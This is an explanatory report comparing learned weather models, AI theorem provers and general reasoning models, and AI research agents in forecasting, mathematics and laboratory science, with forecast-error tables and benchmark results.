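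### How a learned model makes a forecast

A conventional weather model is a physics simulation that divides the atmosphere into boxes. It starts from an estimate of present conditions and uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate what happens in every box over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. Clouds and other processes smaller than a box need separate approximations, which scientists write and tune.

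A learned weather model also starts from present conditions on a grid and moves forward in steps, but a neural network replaces the equations. Developers train the network on decades of past weather to predict conditions some hours later from those at a given moment.

GenCast, a model from Google DeepMind, takes the weather at two moments and predicts the weather 12 hours later. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains that each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. The grid has a point every quarter of a degree (about 28 km at the equator), which gives 1,440 × 721 points, or slightly over a million. The network predicts more than 80 variables at each point, so each step produces more than 80 million numbers. Errors also carry forward, and if each step made them 10% larger, they would be about 17 times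 as large after 30 steps (1.1^30).

A single forecast also can't express uncertainty. Suppose a cyclone is equally likely to end up in either of two places, and will lower the air pressure there by 60 hectopascals. A network trained to minimise its squared error does best by predicting a drop of 30 hectopascals in both places, which gives two weak storms when there will be one strong one. GenCast avoids this by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, as AlphaFold 3 does, to produce one definite outcome. Running it again with different noise produces another. If the storm comes ashore in 10 of 50 runs, forecasters can put the chance of landfall at about 20%.

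### From GraphCast to daily use

DeepMind's GraphCast was one of the first learned models to beat the best physics-based ones. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that it did better than the most accurate single-forecast systems on 90% of 1,380 targets, where a target is one quantity at one height and one lead time. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) compared their model with the leading physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. GenCast did better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, but each system was scored against a different record of the true weather, so the results are not fully comparable.

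The ensemble that GenCast beat belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which soon put its own learned model into daily use. ECMWF (2025) announced that its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) began running alongside the physics-based system on 25 February 2025. The centre claimed gains of up to 20% on some measures and a roughly thousandfold reduction in energy use per forecast. It added an ensemble version in July.

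Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, found that AIFS's forecasts for the days ahead typically had errors 5–15% lower than the physics-based system's. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. It was much better at predicting where a cyclone would go, but generally worse at predicting its strength, because it made storms too weak. A second version in 2026 added ocean waves and snow cover, and ECMWF reports that it beats the physics-based system on both.

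To address weak storms, DeepMind added historical storm records to its training data. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), its cyclone model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and a database of almost 5,000 past storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the company's lead cyclone researcher tells the AFP news agency that it has no hurricane-specific model and instead uses its everyday weather model at the limits of what it can do. Within meteorology, the broader system has overtaken models built only for hurricanes. This doesn't show that breadth alone made the difference, because the older hurricane models also differ in using physics equations instead of learning from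 data.

### The 2025 hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours for each storm in its area, giving the position of the centre and the maximum wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare these with the "best track", their considered reconstruction of what each storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give average errors for the human forecasts and DeepMind's model on the same Atlantic storms:

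| Hours ahead | Position, human (nautical miles) | Position, DeepMind (nautical miles) | Wind, human (knots) | Wind, DeepMind (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

DeepMind's largest advantage was at three days, when its position error was 18% smaller than the human forecasters'. The forecasters were slightly ahead at five days, though that comparison is based on only 59 forecasts. The two were about equal on wind speed.

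The Center also expresses errors as skill, the percentage improvement on a simple baseline that uses only past storms' behaviour and the present storm's motion:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The baseline's three-day position error was 293.5 nautical miles. The human forecasts reduced that error by 72% and DeepMind's by 77%, so the gap between them was small compared with the improvement either made over the baseline.

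The results were more lopsided in the eastern Pacific. DeepMind's position error at four days was 56.7 nautical miles, 27% smaller than the forecasters' 77.8, but the forecasters predicted wind speed more accurately at every lead time.

The Center used AI models in its daily work for the first time that season, so its forecasters could often see DeepMind's prediction before they issued their own. The official errors therefore probably understate the model's lead over people working without it. They can also make the forecasters seem less useful than they are. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) explains that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials can't order an evacuation and cancel it every six hours.

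Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day, is one of the hardest things to predict. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts by dividing correct warnings by the sum of correct warnings, false alarms and missed events. For example, ten correct warnings, five false alarms and five misses would score 0.5. From 2023 to 2025, human forecasts scored higher than the models in the comparison, but forecasters had access to DeepMind's model only in 2025.

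The forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, suggest that the model had become useful here as well. When Melissa was still a Category 1 storm with winds of 80 miles per hour, the Center predicted that it would reach Category 5, the top of the scale. The Center had never made such an explicit forecast before. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that it relied largely on DeepMind. The forecasters still had to decide whether to trust the model, which could have been wrong.

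### The 2026 season

The Center will probably publish official figures for 2026 next spring, since its 2025 report came out in March. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, has compiled preliminary figures through 6 September that combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10 reports that, in these figures, DeepMind's position errors at five days were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. On wind speed, DeepMind did only about as well as the official forecast, and the best results came from a method that combines several models and corrects their known biases.

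The Atlantic season provided little evidence. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), it had ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, which struck Florida in October. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first showed Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore there, near Destin. The Center had kept its own forecast close to DeepMind's from the start, so both forecast Isaias well, and the storm doesn't show which is the better forecaster.

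Reports from two storms differ on how steady the model's forecasts are, and two storms are too few to settle the question. Its predicted path for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, shifted much more than the official one, and Franklin thought the Center had settled on the right track sooner, even though DeepMind's average error was smaller. But Michael Brennan, the Center's director, cited steadiness as a reason for trusting AI models on Isaias, saying that they had changed less from run to run than the physics-based ones.

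### What physics and human experts supply

Nobody has measured the whole atmosphere. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites leave large gaps, which meteorologists fill by combining the measurements with a short forecast from a physics-based model. In the simplest version, they weight each source by one over its squared error. If the model gives 10°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer gives 12°C with an error of half a degree, the weights are 1 and 4:

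(1 × 10 + 4 × 12) / 5 = 11.6°C

Applying a much more elaborate version of this to old measurements produces a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather at every point on a grid. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reanalysis that ECMWF made with its physics-based system. ECMWF trained the latest AIFS ensemble on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on more recent estimates from its daily forecasting.

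Learned models also need a starting point for every new forecast. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that this, too, mostly comes from ERA5 or the physics-based system. If ECMWF switched that system off, AIFS would keep what it had learned but would have no estimate of this morning's weather to start from. Physics-based modelling therefore supplied training data for these models, as laboratory measurements did for AlphaFold, but they also need it every day to start new forecasts.

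Cyclone records depend on human judgement as well. The Hurricane Center describes its best track as a subjectively smoothed history of the storm. DeepMind trained its model on records compiled by experts, so part of what the model learned is how specialists interpret incomplete evidence.

Learned models also seem to inherit faults from their training data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that two operational models still produced storms with about the same range of intensities as ERA5, even after fine-tuning on a different record. Machine learning is not the only cause of AIFS's weak storms, since ECMWF's physics-based model also showed little or no skill at predicting wind speed in the Hurricane Center's 2025 figures. ECMWF's remedy, described in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, is a second learned system that predicts AIFS's errors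 from the surrounding winds, temperature and humidity. In tests on 2025 storms it cut the intensity error to about a third, according to Local 10, but so far it corrects only the single forecast, not the ensemble.

### Storms unlike those in the training data

A learned model might predict strong storms well only because it has trained on many of them. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that the training data contain no example of it.

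Researchers trained several copies of FourCastNet, a learned weather model. One copy was trained on all the data, and another on the same data without cyclones of Category 3 or above. The two forecast global weather about equally well, but the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. It did not extrapolate from the many weaker cyclones in its training data.

When the team removed strong storms in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there to some extent, presumably because it had learned from such storms in other oceans. This transfer between oceans is a real but limited form of generalisation.

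This result is consistent with the success on Melissa, because DeepMind's training data included earlier Category 5 hurricanes. Learned models can still forecast dangerous weather well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* examined 178 cyclones and found that the two operational models outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than worldwide.

Learned models have done worse on less familiar events. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, a Chinese learned model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. The model predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse for rare storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported a broader finding in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*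 (2026).

The equations of physics apply to a record-breaking storm as much as to an ordinary one, though a coarse grid or a bad approximation can still spoil the forecast. A network has only the regularities it learned in training. The practical answer for a forecasting office is to run both kinds of model, but someone then has to recognise when the current storm is unlike past ones. Nobody can repeat Sun's experiment on human forecasters, because they have all read about Category 5 storms.

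### Forecasting and atmospheric science

Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist who has advised the Hurricane Center, calls DeepMind's the best-performing computer model meteorologists have ever seen, but he told KJZZ that meteorologists don't know why it gets a forecast right or wrong. DeepMind says that explaining how the model predicts a cyclone's strength on a coarse grid is also an open research question. Meteorologists had thought this required a very fine grid, because the processes that drive a cyclone's strength are concentrated around the storm's core. The model uses points 28 km apart, and a smaller version performs well at 111 km.

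A learned model can still help with research. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) wanted to construct plausible storms that nobody has observed. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looked for small changes to its starting conditions that would make it turn west, as Hurricane Sandy did before hitting the US East Coast in 2012. Their weather model let them calculate how each change would affect the outcome, so they could find the right changes by gradient descent. The altered Fiona followed a track like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. The researchers chose the question, defined what counted as a Sandy-like storm, and had to judge whether the result was physically believable.

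Learned models, like the physics-based models they are replacing, are instruments that don't do atmospheric science by themselves, though the learned ones are now often more accurate. Narrow systems have clearly outperformed people at a task that whole professions perform, but predicting a storm's position and wind speed is only part of a forecaster's job. The Hurricane Center's staff also choose which models to trust for a given storm and decide when to warn the public.

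To answer DeepMind's open question, a researcher would have to suggest what information about a storm's core survives on a coarse grid, design runs to test the idea, and interpret the results. A weather network could carry out the runs, but it outputs only the next state of the atmosphere, so a person or a different kind of system would have to do the rest.

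## Mathematics: proof systems and general reasoning models

Narrow systems in weather forecasting compete with physics simulations and people, but in mathematics they have also competed with general reasoners, often on the same problems and in the same year. This makes mathematics the closest thing yet to a race between the two approaches.

In his September 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems, perhaps by having one system set problems for another. He thought it could become far better than any human at this without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a "shallow" mind might be enough if people needed only a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory. It would practise on its own, memorise a vast number of fairly simple proof patterns, and search them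 so widely and deeply that it could do without the abstractions human mathematicians rely on. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

Ngo answered that he had meant a mind that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do, and perhaps understands nothing else. Both this mind and the shallow prover would be narrow systems. The shallow prover should do well when a proof is a long or unlikely combination of known techniques, while Ngo's specialist should also handle proofs that need a new idea.

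### Two narrow systems at the 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school pupils. Contestants get six problems, each worth seven points, and have two sessions of four and a half hours to write full proofs.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, handles only the geometry problems. Its deduction engine applies fixed rules to a diagram until it can derive nothing new. Many olympiad proofs need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention, and there are infinitely many to choose from. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests one and the engine tries again. A schoolbook theorem shows how the two parts work together. In triangle ABC, the sides AB and AC are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too.

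1. The engine, if it has no rule about such triangles, gets stuck.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine compares triangles ABD and ACD. AB equals AC, BD equals CD, and the triangles share the side AD.
4. Triangles with three equal sides have equal angles, so the angles at B and C are equal.

In AlphaGeometry, a language model makes suggestions and a separate engine does all the deducing, so a bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof. DeepMind trained the language model from scratch on about 100 million theorems that a program generated from random diagrams, so it had seen no human proofs or ordinary text. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems. The best earlier program had solved 10, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

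AlphaProof, from the same company, works in Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. Lean's core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. AlphaProof suggests a step, Lean returns what is left to prove, and AlphaProof explores many sequences of steps this way, much as AlphaZero explores chess moves. When a sequence completes a proof, training makes the network more likely to choose similar steps in future. This is reinforcement learning, and Lean is an unusually good source of rewards because it rejects incorrect proofs.

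Far too few problems existed in Lean to train on, so DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced tens of millions of formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but the network could still learn from proving or disproving them.

On the problems of the July 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. People gave the systems advantages that contestants didn't have, translating the problems into formal language and allowing up to three days for some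 solutions.

Narrow systems were clearly ahead at this point. School mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to *FrontierMath*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

AlphaProof counts as narrow because it works only in Lean, but a general model, Gemini, helped to build it. DeepMind could have managed without Gemini by paying people to translate the problems into Lean. If each problem took an hour, a million problems would take 500 people one year. That would be expensive, but it would cost much less than determining the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. The original AlphaGeometry used no general model. The 2024 results are therefore fairly good evidence that a narrow system can reach this level without help from a general model.

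### The general models catch up

One year later, an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points on the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. The Decoder reports that it worked in the same two sessions as the contestants, with no internet, code or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists chosen by OpenAI marked the proofs. A version of Gemini called Deep Think also scored 35 under the contest's time limit, and the olympiad's coordinators marked its work.

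Formal provers had improved as well. Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, both wrote their proofs in Lean.

| System | Olympiad | Problems solved (of 6) | Language of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 4 | Formal |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 5 | Ordinary |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 5 | Ordinary |
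| Seed-Prover | 2025 | 4, and a fifth after the deadline | Formal |
| Aristotle | 2025 | 5 | Formal |

The four systems solved nearly the same number of problems in 2025. I would not read much into a difference of one problem, since all four failed on the sixth.

The general models were more convenient because they read the problems as printed and finished within the contest's nine hours. Lean had checked every step of the formal provers' proofs, so those proofs were more certain and nobody had to trust a marker.

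Both general models had some special preparation. OpenAI says it did not train its model specifically for olympiad problems, but one team member described to Scientific American "a mad dash" to get a model ready for the contest. DeepMind gave Gemini a collection of good solutions and some advice on olympiad problems. By the test of breadth, this preparation would make the models narrow only if it had left them unable to do other work well, and there is no sign that it did.

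### From set questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level questions from Epoch that are much harder than olympiad problems but, like them, have known solutions. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between those dates, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections alone could hardly explain such a rise.

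Open problems make a better test, since no model can have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. But it can be hard to tell whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed.

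In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about the unit-distance problem. The problem, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three square grid, for example, give 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* the number of pairs can grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found an infinite family of arrangements that beat his limit, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports OpenAI's statement that this was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no special method for searching through proofs.

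Specialised systems were still producing new mathematics that month. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom that writes proofs in Lean. Ken Ono, the company's founding mathematician, said that it had sometimes solved an open research problem in about 24 hours without help, producing a complete, machine-checked proof. He called OpenAI's result an "exciting development" and Axiom's work "complementary, but different". The general model had solved the more famous problem, but nobody had tested both systems on the same problems with the same budget, so the comparison rests on what each company chose to announce.

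### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that companies announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to avoid this. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal.

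Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could use mathematical software and search an offline collection of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A separate program then checked that the model had proved the original statement without adding assumptions.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other general models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. At $300 an attempt, each of Astra's solutions cost roughly $10,000. One concerned networks whose points can almost be split into two groups so that every line runs between the groups. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that some of these networks would still need infinitely many colours if no two joined points could share one. Astra proved that three colours are enough when lines within a group are rare enough.

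Epoch also let Astra try again with larger budgets, and it solved three more. The oldest was a question that Erdős first asked in 1931, at the age of 18. Take the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. Every selection from them has a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest of *n* such numbers can be, compared with 2^*n*:

- for 1, 2, 4 and 8, the ratio is 8/16 = 0.5
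- for 3, 5, 6 and 7, it is 7/16, or about 0.44
- the best construction before Astra brought it down to about 0.22 for large sets

Erdős conjectured that the ratio can't fall below some fixed positive number. Astra found a way to make it as small as one likes.

Success on a single attempt depends partly on luck. Astra solved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts, so a test with one attempt would probably have missed them. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions.

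These results also bear on whether Astra is the shallow mind that Yudkowsky described. It disproved the colouring conjecture six times, and Adamczewski and Bloom think those disproofs contain three distinct arguments. A model that had memorised a proof would be unlikely to produce three, and in any case no proof existed to memorise. But Bloom warns that an overlooked small change to existing methods may be enough to solve even a famous problem, and experts need time to tell whether a proof contains a new idea. A very wide search among familiar techniques could still account for some of the results.

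No formal provers took part in Epoch's test. The nearest comparison in the paper is a formal proof-search agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 statements of Erdős problems, of which it resolved nine. The success rates in both tests were about 3%, but they do not show that the systems are equally good, because nobody had selected the 353 statements for difficulty and some were variants or parts of larger problems.

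The requirement to use Lean may have held the general models back. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the written proof of the unit-distance result took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The written proof could cite a deep theorem in a sentence, but Lean's library did not contain that theorem, so the formal version had to include a full proof of it.

By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems on the list had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

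### The 722 manuscripts

The model behind that release had already attracted attention in September, when OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether, under the equations for moving fluids, a flow that starts out smooth can break down. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 copies of the model worked together for 88 hours and produced a proof that it can. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it, according to a company account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. By then, a general model was doing the kind of formal work that DeepMind had built AlphaProof to do.

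Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, the result is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of math results from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but this is a rough guide to the success rate, because one group can cover several problems and OpenAI left out results it thought too minor. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

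OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

The checking is still going on. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some contain errors, possibly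 serious ones.

Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof matches the original problem, and the Lean proof may not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, so the model may have produced two different proofs.

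Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version addressed the right problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied that it did. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

This is close to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2021, a proof that a machine can check and people can't follow. The proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the obstacle was the amount of difficult work and not a missing idea, which makes the resemblance stronger. Witten guesses that the other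 half of the problem, which has no comparable programme to build on, is still far from a solution.

### How specialised was the model?

A general model can also produce a shallow proof. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the manuscripts to an "internal frontier model", which the company has also described as a large advance on many benchmarks. Those descriptions fit the successor to a general model better than they fit a dedicated theorem prover.

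But these are the company's own descriptions, and outsiders can't test the model on problems in other fields, such as geology. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI has disclosed neither the model's name nor, according to Scientific American, the prompts. The company may have trained it on an unusual amount of mathematics, though that alone would not make it narrow. The model is probably a general reasoner, but the manuscripts can't establish this.

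GPT-6 Astra is a safer example because OpenAI has released it and people use it for much besides mathematics. Its solutions to five Erdős problems are a smaller achievement than the manuscripts, but they come with a known budget, machine-checked proofs and a record of the failures. They show that a general reasoner can do original mathematics. The evidence that general reasoners now lead is the unit-distance result and the October release. No specialised prover has publicly matched either. The lead looks real, but a fair comparison with equal budgets could show that it is smaller than it appears from the announcements.

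### Why other sciences may be different

Bensinger's forecast is about sciences that require a good understanding of the physical world, so it does not cover pure mathematics. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so a model can try many arguments without waiting for experiments, and Lean can reject bad proofs on the same computer. Writing about an earlier model, OpenAI singled out fields with axiomatic foundations as promising for this kind of research.

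AlphaProof, a narrow system, had the same automatic checker earlier, so the checker does not explain why general models overtook narrow ones. If exact rewards and unlimited practice were all that mattered, mathematics should have suited narrow systems best, as board games did. The general models' success therefore supports the direction of Bensinger's forecast more than an equal success in a field less favourable to narrow systems would.

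A likelier explanation is that people write mathematics in words and symbols, which language models learn from. Training on most of the literature exposes a model to techniques from every branch, and proofs often borrow techniques from distant branches. Weather records and protein structures are mostly numbers, and specialised networks still lead at prediction in those fields. If this explanation is right, general reasoners should do well at the parts of chemistry that chemists write about, such as planning a synthesis, and worse at the parts that depend on large tables of measurements.

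Mathematicians pose questions as well as settle conjectures. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, and that finding the right question is often harder. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspected that the model itself had posed some of the questions in the October release, because these were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the model did pose them, it has begun to do a part of the job that no formal prover was built to do.

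## Laboratory research: general reasoners using narrow tools

Testing an idea in chemistry or biology, unlike in mathematics, requires someone to make the compound or grow the cells, and it can take weeks to find out that the idea is wrong. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, so a system gets little feedback to learn from. Laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

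To cover a whole field, a system would have to complete that loop on many kinds of problem. A research project has roughly six steps, and narrow systems and general reasoners contribute differently to each.

| Step | Narrow systems | General reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Rank the options on a list | Propose questions within a broad brief |
| Reading | Find papers and extract facts | Compare findings across many papers, with some errors |
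| Forming a hypothesis | Predict a structure or property | Propose explanations and ways to test them |
| Designing and running the experiment | Choose the next conditions and operate instruments | Write the plan and instruct the instruments |
| Analysing the results | Interpret one kind of data | Choose the analysis and say what it means |
| Persuading others | Very little | Write papers, which experts may reject |

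Narrow systems can contribute even at the first step. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes a drug-discovery system that searched texts and other data, estimated each candidate's chance of success, and chose a protein called TNIK as the best target. The project later reached phase 2 trials in patients. Choosing the target was important, but people had already decided that the project needed one.

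### Co-Scientist and its hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025, reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* as a team of agents, each a copy of Gemini with its own instructions. A scientist types in a research goal. One agent proposes hypotheses and a second looks for flaws in them. A third stages debates between pairs of hypotheses and picks the winners, and a fourth tries to improve the best ones.

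The wins and losses give each hypothesis an Elo rating, the measure that chess players use. On the usual chess scale, a hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76% of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) ≈ 0.76

Across 203 research goals, the Elo ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on each goal. However, its own agents judged the debates behind those ratings, so the later hypotheses may only have been better at winning debates. More reassuringly, in a small blind test on 11 open biomedical problems, experts rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses above those of other AI systems for novelty and impact. Some newer reasoning models got nearly as high Elo ratings with much less computing, so better models may make part of Co-Scientist's elaborate setup unnecessary.

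Laboratory experiments supported Co-Scientist's hypotheses in three applications. It proposed existing drugs that killed leukaemia cells in culture at doses relevant to patients. It also proposed new treatment targets for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and tests on small pieces of laboratory-grown liver tissue supported them. Experts helped in all three applications, and Co-Scientist carried out none of the experiments.

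The third application concerned how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés of Imperial College London and his team had worked on the problem for ten years and had an unpublished answer. Co-Scientist took two days to reach the same answer, that the DNA spreads by using tails from different viruses. According to Sözcü's *Yapay zekadan hızlı çözüm! Bilim insanlarının yıllarını alan sonuca iki günde ulaştı*, which relays a BBC report, Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no. He also said the system had suggested an idea his team had never considered.

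Comparing two days with ten years is unfair to the biologists. They had to find out that the question was worth asking and then gather evidence for their answer. Co-Scientist was given a well-chosen question and returned a hypothesis, which nobody would have known was right without the team's experiments.

### Robin, Kosmos and the accuracy of a report

Co-Scientist does not analyse experimental data. Robin, which researchers at the non-profit FutureHouse built in 2025, alternates between searching the literature and analysing data, mainly to find new treatments. Its agents share little information with each other. Some of the same researchers then built Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific to deal with that weakness. Kosmos's agents write their findings into a shared, structured record, which the system uses to choose its next tasks (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025).

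A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and Kosmos works for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code, nearly ten times as many lines as Robin. It cites either a paper or the underlying code for every statement in its final reports.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The scientists supported 79.4% overall, but the results varied by type:

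| Type of statement | Accurate | Number implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Kosmos was least accurate at interpretation, the work that most resembles a scientist's reasoning. That accuracy estimate rests on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each type, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579), so a scientist still has to check the conclusion before relying on it.

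Mitchener and colleagues also estimated how much human work a run replaces. They allowed 15 minutes to read a paper, two hours for each of 166 data analyses, and 174 working hours a month:

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

Scientists who had worked with Kosmos gave a higher average estimate of about six months. Both estimates may be too high. The calculation assumes a person would need to read all 1,500 papers, when an expert might know which 50 matter. The other estimate relies on the scientists' guesses about how long they would have taken.

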